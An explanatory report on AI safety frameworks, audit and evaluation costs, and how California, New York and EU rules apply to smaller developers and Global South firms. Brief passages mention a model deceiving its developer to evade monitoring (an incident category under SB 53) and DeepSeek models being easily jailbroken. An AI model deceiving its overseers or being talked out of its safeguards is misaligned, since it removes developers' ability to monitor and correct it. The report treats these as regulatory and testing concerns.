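# AI safety frameworks and the cost of auditing for smaller developers and the Global South

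## What are AI safety frameworks and audits, and who are the smaller developers?

An AI safety framework is a developer's written policy for identifying, testing for and limiting the serious risks of its AI models. An AI audit is a structured, independent examination, with documented findings, of an AI system or the organisation behind it. Both are part of assurance, the wider process of assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and communicating the result. Large companies, most of them American, wrote most of the existing frameworks, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have since attached legal duties to them.

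Smaller developers are firms, university groups and non-profits that build or adapt AI without the revenue or staff of the leading laboratories. Many work in the Global South, a term for developing and emerging economies. Rules based on the practices of the largest companies could cost more than small firms can pay, leaving the market to those that can. But exempting small firms could leave people unprotected, since a wrongly refused loan does the same damage whatever the size of the company that made the software. California's legislators gave weight to the concern about cost in a 2025 law that exempts smaller companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, welcomed the law partly because of that exemption.

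### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks work as a set of if-then rules. For biological weapons, for example, the developer first writes a threat model, which describes how an AI model might help someone cause mass deaths. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes plausible. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold was the ability to give significant help with such weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Staff then run evaluations, which are tests of what the model does. They have to try hard to bring out its abilities, because a carelessly prompted model looks safer than it is.

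If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft. Others, such as filters on questions and answers, limit what users can get out of it. A developer that cannot put the safeguards in place is supposed to hold back the release or stop development. The rest of the document covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and how the policy may change. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, written by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson for the UK's AI Security Institute, groups these elements into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

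Actual frameworks often leave parts out. For *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, checked twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven committed the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing.

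### Standards, legal checks and audits: the case of a credit score

A hypothetical twelve-person firm in Nairobi sells small lenders a tool that calculates credit scores from applicants' mobile-money records. The danger is that the tool will reject people who would have repaid, and do so more often in one group than in another, not that it will help build a weapon. Most safety frameworks have little to offer such a firm, though Cohere's and Nvidia's do cover unlawful discrimination.

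A management standard fits the firm better. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policy, division of responsibilities, risk assessments, records, internal audits and corrections. Any organisation that makes or uses AI can adopt it. But the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for credit scores or a capability level at which a model is too dangerous to release, so a firm could follow it and still sell a poor tool. By contrast, each developer writes its own safety framework, which addresses what particular models can do.

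A conformity assessment is a legally required check that a system meets the law's requirements before it is sold. The EU AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Once the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, the Nairobi firm could not sell its tool to a bank in Spain without first showing that it meets them, including those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Providers of credit-scoring systems do this check themselves, while some other products must be checked by an outside body.

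People often use four further words as if they were interchangeable, and the prices attached to them differ a good deal.

- Evaluation: the firm takes ten thousand old loans whose outcomes it knows, runs the tool on them, and compares the errors for women and for men.
- Audit: an outsider examines whether that test was sound, whether the old loans resemble today's applicants, who may overrule a score and what happens to complaints, then writes down the findings. An audit can include new evaluations, but much of it concerns people and paperwork that no test of the software would reach.
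- Certification: an outside body declares that the firm meets a standard. A lender then gets a yes or a no, where an audit report would have given it forty pages to read. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 vouches for the firm's management and leaves open whether the scores are accurate.
- Accreditation: a recognised authority, usually a national one, examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent. The firm never meets this authority, yet it helps to pay for it through the certifier's fee, and if no accredited certifier works nearby it has to bring one in from abroad.

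### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary commitments recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Among other things, each company promised to publish a safety framework covering how it assesses the risks of its models and when it might decide not to deploy one. By February 2025, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025).

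By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had kept their promise to publish a framework. Six had not, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Nine of the eleven American signatories had kept the promise, compared with three of the nine others: Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. No signatory came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

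Cost may well be one reason for that gap, but Mistral's case suggests it is not the only one. The French company scored lowest of nine in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an expert grading of safety practices, and the institute complained that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. A company with that attitude would not write a framework even if the cost were covered.

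The number of published frameworks stood at twelve for most of 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, still found twelve publishers. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek issued a risk policy (*China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, Yicai Global, 2026). DeepSeek had never signed the Seoul commitments, but its policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It brings the number of published frameworks to at least thirteen.

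DeepSeek's policy also gives an idea of the staff a policy like this requires. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes an ethics committee of at least seven members, which would be more than half the staff of the firm in Nairobi. The members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee must approve any public release of weights once a model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model in one of the four risk areas.

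### Did the smaller publishers do worse?

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, scored all twelve frameworks that existed in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It marks each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and combines the marks into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The table shows each framework's overall score and how many of METR's nine elements it contains.

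| Company | Home country | Elements in METR's comparison (of 9) | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | United States | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | United States | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | United States | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | United States | 8 | 18% |
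| xAI | United States | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | United States | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | United States | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | South Korea | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | Canada | 4 | 8% |

Magic, Naver and Cohere fill the last three places and average about 10%. The eight big American developers average 22%. G42 breaks the pattern by coming third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. ("Smaller" is relative here: Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine, and G42 is a large technology group.)

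SaferAI, which scored G42's framework, also helped write it. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder said "we co-wrote the G42 risk management framework" (Campos, 2025). Stelling and colleagues also disclose the connection. Outside expertise may be able to lift a newcomer's policy above those of far richer companies, which would help anyone hoping to share costs. Or SaferAI may have given high marks to a framework written to suit its own preferences. METR's comparison offers some support for the first explanation, since it found all nine elements in G42's framework, but METR checked only whether each element was present.

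Money does not explain the rest of the ranking very well either. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, scored 16%. Cohere came last partly because of its choice about which risks matter. It declined to cover nuclear and radiological risks or self-replicating AI because it considers the research behind those fears immature, and concentrated on malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. That list may be more useful to a business customer such as a lender, but criteria borrowed from nuclear power were bound to give it a lower score.

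The scores also measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual published report on the model, although its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with thin paperwork from a careless one with good paperwork. A small firm with no policy staff seems more likely to be careful but have thin paperwork, so a low score is weaker evidence against it than against Amazon.

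SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. Across the revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, so a developer that copies a leading company's framework today may be copying a weaker one than SaferAI scored.

### Four kinds of smaller actor

"Small developer" covers organisations with quite different costs. A laboratory that trains its own general-purpose model, as Cohere and Magic do, has to address nearly everything in a safety framework, from threat models to protecting the model's weights. It may also be subject to laws that apply above a set amount of training computation. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in template for laboratories behind the leaders. The developer starts with cheap public benchmarks and takes on fuller testing only when its model's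 scores cross thresholds it has set in advance. Even in the first stage, the laboratory consults an outside auditor every three to six months. The template's example scores date from 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o got 85.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A laboratory that set its thresholds near those scores now might need fuller testing for its first model.

Far more firms adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If the Nairobi firm used such a model to explain its credit decisions in Swahili, it would save the cost of training. But it would not have seen the original training data, and its own changes might undo some of the safe behaviour that the original developer tested. The download also leaves out any filters that run on the original developer's servers, so the firm would have to build its own protections or go without. DeepSeek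 accepts this point, and Liu reports that every model the company plans to release openly must be tested in all four risk areas without those server-side protections.

A savings cooperative that buys the finished scoring tool is a deployer and writes no code. Its costs come from reading the supplier's documents, training loan officers to question a score, keeping records and answering applicants who complain. It usually cannot look inside the product, so if a regulator asks how the tool treats women, the cooperative depends on the supplier for an answer unless it can afford to test the tool on its own members. An organisation can hold more than one of these positions. The Nairobi firm, for example, also becomes a deployer when it buys software to screen its job applicants.

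Rules that cost developers and deployers money bring customers to local auditors. But an auditor must first pay for staff who understand both statistics and lending, for computing, and perhaps for accreditation, and it needs clients willing to open their systems to it. Few countries seem to have much of this capacity yet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found most relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance. A small firm in such a country may struggle to find anyone nearby who can audit its product, even if the country has a ministry in charge of AI.

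## Which requirements reach a small developer?

A small firm needs an auditor only if a law, a customer or an investor requires one. The American laws on catastrophic risk apply only to models that took an enormous amount of computation to train, and their main duties fall only on companies with large revenues. Opponents of AI safety laws often argue that the paperwork will crush small laboratories, but this is mostly wrong about the American laws. The argument has more force against the EU AI Act, which covers many smaller models and also regulates certain uses of AI regardless of who sells them. The hypothetical firm in Nairobi could come under the EU's law with its first sale to a Spanish bank, even if it never comes under California's.

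### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. After amendments to the New York law, both laws use the same two thresholds.

The first is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is a reasonable assumption, a developer would have to run about 7,900 of them for a year to reach that threshold. The second is a revenue threshold. A "large frontier developer" has crossed the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table lists the duties of developers above and below the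 revenue threshold, taken from the statutes as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Duty | Over 10²⁶ operations, revenue up to $500 million | Over both lines |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
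| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Same |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and about compliance with its own framework |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers (California only) | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
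| Register and share the regulator's costs (New York only) | No | Yes |
| Fines for breaking these rules | None | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold faces fairly light requirements. Its report must include a website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, most of which would already be on the download page.

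Incident reports should be rare, because most reportable incidents involve death or injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A developer would have to watch its model closely to notice that, but California's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the law doesn't require low-revenue developers to look for one.

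Neither state can fine a low-revenue developer for neglecting these duties. But California lets employees sue over retaliation, and the court can order the employer to pay their legal fees.

Gluck, a policy analyst, writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law is meant for small developers, but that some of the duties apply regardless of revenue. Both statements are true, because a laboratory with access to 10²⁶ operations may have little revenue but is not small in other ways. It might have billions of dollars from investors and no product yet.

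Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only about five to eight companies exceed both thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article describes 10²⁶ operations as far beyond any existing model, which looks like a mistake. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that outside analysts already placed a few models above that threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

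The New York and California laws can apply to foreign developers. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, and SB 53 has no clause limiting it to Californian companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Bangalore that crossed the laws' thresholds could therefore owe reports to both states. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities only if they are in the state. A firm that only adapts someone else's frontier model seems to fall outside both laws, because a developer counts as a frontier developer based on the computing power it has used or intends to use.

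New York's revenue threshold is a concession to developers with little income. According to Morrison Foerster, the original act defined large developers by computation, and the amendment replaced this with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In early December 2026, Congress was still considering three bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would cover "frontier" or "advanced" models, but the paper gives no compute or revenue figure for any of them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have scaled its duties,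 including independent audits, to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of its sponsors said that it covered only a handful of companies.

Where a federal threshold is set would matter more to a small developer than where California's is set. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. A start-up can write California's short report in a day or so, but it may not survive months of waiting for approval with nothing to sell. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to satisfy both levels of government.

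### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses, and a firm can come under both. The rules for models depend on how much computation is used in training and have no revenue threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is a thousandth of the American threshold, and about what eight H100 chips can do in a year. Training a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly this many operations.

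The 10²³ figure is a guide, with exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not covered, because it can do only one thing, but an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10²³ could be. The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation. Its earlier list of examples included several models below 10²³ from university groups and research non-profits, which it decided were not typical of the developers the Act was meant for.

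Even so, the EU's threshold covers far more developers than California's. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, the technology news site The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations, and another 126 that might be. Many of those models share a developer, but they must still come from far more than five to eight companies.

A provider, meaning whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, has to do the following:

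- keep technical documentation, which the authorities can ask to see
- give information about the model to firms that build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

These duties apply to providers anywhere in the world. Uploading a model to a public repository may count as putting it on the market if people in the EU can download it.

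According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source developers are exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing an EU representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. For a laboratory in Accra or Dhaka, the most useful part of the exemption may be not having to pay a representative in Europe.

To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, charge nothing for the model, and choose a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission says a model doesn't qualify if its licence limits it to research or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. A university group that chooses a non-commercial licence out of caution could therefore take on more paperwork than one that releases its model without restrictions.

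The strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The provider must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemption doesn't cover these models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much computation. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking any of these rules.

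### When does a firm that fine-tunes a model become its provider?

Most small developers adapt existing models, so the rules on fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) probably matter more to them than any other rules for models. The European Commission says that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

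Suppose the Nairobi firm takes an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and spends 10²² operations teaching it to explain credit decisions in Swahili. On the chip described earlier, that is about 290 days of work, or nine days for a cluster of 32. The comparison goes like this:

- A third of the original computation is 5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.
- The firm's share is 10²² ÷ (5 × 10²⁴), or 0.2% of the original.
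- It could do about 167 times as much fine-tuning before reaching the line.

So the firm isn't the provider of a general-purpose model and doesn't need any of the documentation above for its Swahili version. The European Commission expects the same for most fine-tuning.

The margin can shrink a great deal if the original developer never disclosed how much computation it used. A firm that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it must use a substitute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the substitute is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The Nairobi firm would still be under the line, but by a factor of about three instead of 167. A second, larger round of training could take it over, even though the missing figure changes nothing about the model or the work. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵, which leaves far more room. A firm that plans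 several rounds of fine-tuning has a good reason to choose a model whose developer publishes its training computation.

A firm that crosses the threshold with an ordinary model would face a limited burden, because its documentation has to cover only the changes and its training summary only the new data. If the model already has systemic risk, the firm would have to notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. Few modifications are close to that large today, though the Commission expects the number to grow.

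The guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, but the Commission has said it will follow them when it enforces the Act.

### High-risk uses

The Nairobi firm's credit-scoring tool is high-risk because of its use, regardless of the provider's size or the compute used to train the model. The firm would need a quality management system (documented procedures for design, testing, records and corrections) as well as the conformity assessment. The Act gives smaller firms some relief, and the EU has delayed these duties until December 2027, but neither changes which systems count as high-risk.

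A firm's description of its product affects whether the product is classified as high-risk, because the classification depends on the provider's "intended purpose". Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, as described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), instructions, sales material and technical documents all count as evidence of that purpose. If a provider advertises a tool as suitable for almost anything and doesn't rule out the high-risk uses, the tool counts as high-risk. Adding a sentence that says a product is not for credit or hiring decisions costs nothing, but someone has to know that the sentence is needed. A twelve-person firm probably doesn't have lawyers checking its website for this, as a large company does.

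The firm could also change what the product does. A system that only prepares material for a human decision can be exempt, although the provider still has to register it in an EU database. Under the draft guidance, a system could qualify if it points a person to relevant data, but not if it makes a specific recommendation or evaluation. A tool that collects an applicant's repayment records for a loan officer might be exempt, but it would not be if it added a score. In a similar example from recruitment, Mayer Brown says software that drafts a job description from qualifications a human has chosen could be exempt, but software that chooses the qualifications itself would be high-risk.

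The open-source exemption can make compliance harder for a firm in this position. A developer that qualifies for it doesn't have to supply documentation to those who build on its model. If the Nairobi firm uses such a model in a high-risk system, it still has to document that system, and may have to find out for itself what the model's developer was excused from telling it. The exemption can therefore shift some documentation costs from one small developer to another.

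### How requirements arrive indirectly

Exports are the clearest case, since the sale to the Spanish bank would make the EU's requirements apply even if Kenya had no AI law.

A small exporter could also have to document a general-purpose model it did not train. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to a firm that is also outside the EU, and the firm builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly forbidden use of the model in the EU, such as through a licence clause, the European Commission treats the firm as the provider instead. The one-third rule does not help the firm, because it becomes responsible by bringing the model into the EU, regardless of how much it fine-tuned the model.

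Contracts can extend the rules further. A bank that uses a high-risk system has its own duties, and the obvious way to manage them is to make the supplier promise records, test results and help with complaints. Contractors in the United States could face similar demands. Large frontier developers have to describe how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders, so a small company that tests models for one of them should expect strict security terms. A ministry or development agency could also copy a requirement from a foreign law into a tender or grant agreement, perhaps without asking whether any local bidder can meet it.

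Brookings expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, so that start-ups adopt them even where no law applies. It reports that some venture capital investors worry about the cost to the companies they fund, while others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. Brookings offers a forecast and a few investors' opinions, but no count of lost contracts or bids. These expectations could plausibly shut out small developers that the law doesn't cover, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

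### Do size thresholds miss dangerous models?

An exemption for small developers makes sense only if their models are less dangerous, and there are good reasons to doubt that this will last. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by half each year (an illustrative rate), an ability that first took 4 × 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶, California's threshold, after two years and less after that. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, so when a dangerous ability first appears at a large company, anyone may soon be able to download and adapt a model that has it. The person who adapts the model could stay below every compute threshold described here.

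The revenue threshold suits open-weight models especially badly, because a developer that gives its model away may earn very little from it. Under SB 53, such a developer could release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without writing a safety framework. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

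Writing in October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins gave the example of DeepSeek, whose latest models then fell below the compute threshold. US government testers had found those models far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (talk out of their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The example shows that a model below the threshold can have weak safeguards, but not that it could help someone kill fifty people, the kind of harm SB 53 addresses.

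Supporters of thresholds reply that a developer knows its revenue and can estimate its computation before training starts. But finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability requires proper testing, so a rule based on ability alone would make every small developer pay for testing just to learn whether it was exempt. The European Commission uses computation for now because it is easy to calculate, but admits that it is an imperfect measure of what a model can do and says it is looking for alternatives that smaller developers could use easily.

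The delay of some months between the best closed models and the best open ones also has some value. If new dangers appear first at the largest companies, governments can learn about them from those companies' reports before smaller developers catch up. How much this helps depends on whether anyone uses that time, since a safety framework at OpenAI doesn't stop another laboratory from publishing a similar model six months later.

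Lawmakers can also change the thresholds. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Singer and Phillips-Robins present this as the law's answer to gains in efficiency, but it is only a partial one, because the department must keep the definitions focused on models "at the frontier" and on "well-resourced" developers. It could recommend a lower compute threshold if someone built a leading model with less than 10²⁶ operations, but the law would still not cover a dangerous model a year behind the leaders, or a developer with little money. The legislature would also have to adopt any change the department recommended. The EU's power to designate individual models is a better remedy, since the Commission can single out a worrying model without adding to the costs of every other developer of the same size. But that power only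 covers models that match the most advanced ones, so it could also miss a dangerous model that lags behind.

Some observers have the opposite worry, that developers will stay just under the thresholds by stopping short of 10²⁶ operations or restructuring to keep revenue below $500 million. Brookings mentions this concern but names no company that has done either. Both laws make the obvious workarounds harder. Revenue includes affiliates, so moving a laboratory into a subsidiary doesn't lower the total, and computation includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

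The incentive to stay below the threshold also looks weak for California's $500 million revenue line. The state's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and a company of that size would give up sales to avoid writing a document that many of its competitors already publish. The incentive is stronger at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because the duties above it include real testing and a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ with little loss of performance. The Commission could still designate the model as subject to those duties if it turned out to be as capable as the leading models.

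## What does it cost to test or audit an AI system?

A bias audit of one hiring tool in New York City can cost about $2,000, while a deep, continuous audit of a leading AI company could cost several million dollars a year. The price depends mainly on how much the auditor examines and how much it accepts from the developer without checking. A small developer that has to get "an independent audit" therefore can't estimate its bill until it knows which kind is required.

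### What goes into the price

Suppose the Nairobi firm wants to check 1,000 of its Swahili explanations of credit decisions. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of a word, and each explanation might take 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. Generating all 1,000 would cost about 22 cents with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and $37.50 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at the prices given in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an April article connected with the EvalEval Coalition, an AI evaluation group. Someone who knows both Swahili and lending then has to compare each explanation with the applicant's records. At three minutes each, that takes 50 hours, which will probably cost more than generating them with either model.

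Labour is also the main cost of auditing how a company manages its AI. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes an audit of the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca in late 2021. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, though the auditors ran no technical tests on any model. AstraZeneca's own staff had to find documents and answer interview questions, so the auditors' fee was only part of the cost.

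Access is harder to price. Anyone can pay to send questions to a commercial model, but an auditor needs the developer's consent to see the model's weights or training records. The two sides may spend weeks agreeing on confidentiality. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that more data or computing can sometimes make an audit possible when the developer refuses access to the model. The auditor might then send many times more questions and pay for all of them. Auditors don't need consent to examine open-weight models, but they have to rent chips to run them.

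Someone also has to design the test. PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, has 8,316 separate grading criteria. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts for comparison, each limited to eight hours. That is up to 568 hours of expert work. A small developer can use these public tests without paying for their design, but an auditor who wants questions that the developer can't have trained on has to write new ones.

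Public tests can also have faults. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service test. Looking for such faults is now cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect the tasks in six benchmarks, at an average of about 60 cents a task. A 500-task benchmark would cost $200 to $400 to check.

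### The bill for testing agents

Computing becomes a serious expense when the system being tested is an agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. The best public figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on standard tests, or benchmarks, and records what they cost. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages less than $2 a run and about $490 for each pairing of a model with a benchmark.

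The average hides a huge range. Hugging Face lists the cost of putting one model or agent through each of these tests once:

| Test | What the agent or model does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need research and tools | $7.80–$2,829 |
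| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

In PaperBench, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model used about $400 of paid model access per paper, or $8,000 for all twenty. A second AI model graded the attempts for $66 a paper, which added $1,320, and renting the chips cost a few hundred dollars more. Using o1 itself as a stronger grader would have cost about $830 a paper, twice as much as the attempts. Because many groups could not afford the full test, OpenAI also made a cheaper version, at about $4,200, that grades the code without running it.

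Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On a test of web browsing, one setup of model and supporting software cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. A small developer can save a lot by trying a few cheap setups first. An auditor looking for dangerous abilities can't economise as freely, because a cheap setup may not reveal them.

All these prices are for one attempt at each task, and agents are inconsistent. On τ-bench, an agent that succeeded on 60% of single attempts succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, that figure would be 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. So the agent was reliable on some tasks and bad at others, which nobody could learn from a single run. That difference may matter more to a bank or hospital than the average score.

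Running the $40,000 exercise eight times would cost $320,000, and eight runs of one agent's PaperBench evaluation would cost about $76,000 instead of $9,500. Developers also pay again whenever the model changes. Pythia, a family of open research models, includes 2,464 intermediate versions published so that others could study how models learn, and later researchers noted that testing the versions of a model could cost more than training it. Few developers need to test so many versions, but a firm that updates its product every month has to budget for testing as a recurring expense.

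### Which tests can developers shorten?

Developers can cut most of the cost of tests that have fixed questions and short answers. HELM, a large set of such tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost up to $10,926 in access fees for one model. Other researchers later found that they could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. That would reduce the $10,926 to between $55 and $109.

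A benchmark can be shortened because many of its questions are redundant. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help compare them, and if the same models always fail two questions, the second adds no new information. A method called tinyBenchmarks uses past results to choose the most informative questions. It cut the general-knowledge test MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full score to within about 2%.

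Agent tests don't have thousands of questions to spare. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so it can't be cut a hundredfold. Each task also takes a long series of steps that can go differently every time, and shortening the series would change the task. The best method so far keeps only the moderately difficult tasks, those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. It cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the rankings, which would reduce the $40,000 exercise to between about $11,000 and $20,000. There is no general shortcut for tests that require training a model as part of the task.

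The large savings are less useful for safety testing, because the researchers measured whether the shorter tests preserved rankings. A buyer choosing between two models may need only a ranking, but an auditor often wants to know whether a model ever does something harmful. If a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful behavior is below roughly 3/*n*. That limit is about 3% after 100 trials and about 0.02% after 14,000. A small developer could use a shortened benchmark to compare models cheaply, then spend the savings on longer tests for the few failures that would hurt its customers.

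### Does testing get cheaper over time?

Testing a model of a given ability quickly gets cheaper, but testing the newest models gets more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and produce much more reasoning text before they answer.

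If those rates held, a test that costs $10,000 on today's best model would cost $1,000 to $2,000 next year on a new model that only matches it. The same test on next year's best model would cost $30,000 to $180,000. A developer one year behind the leaders would therefore pay at least $28,000 less for the test.

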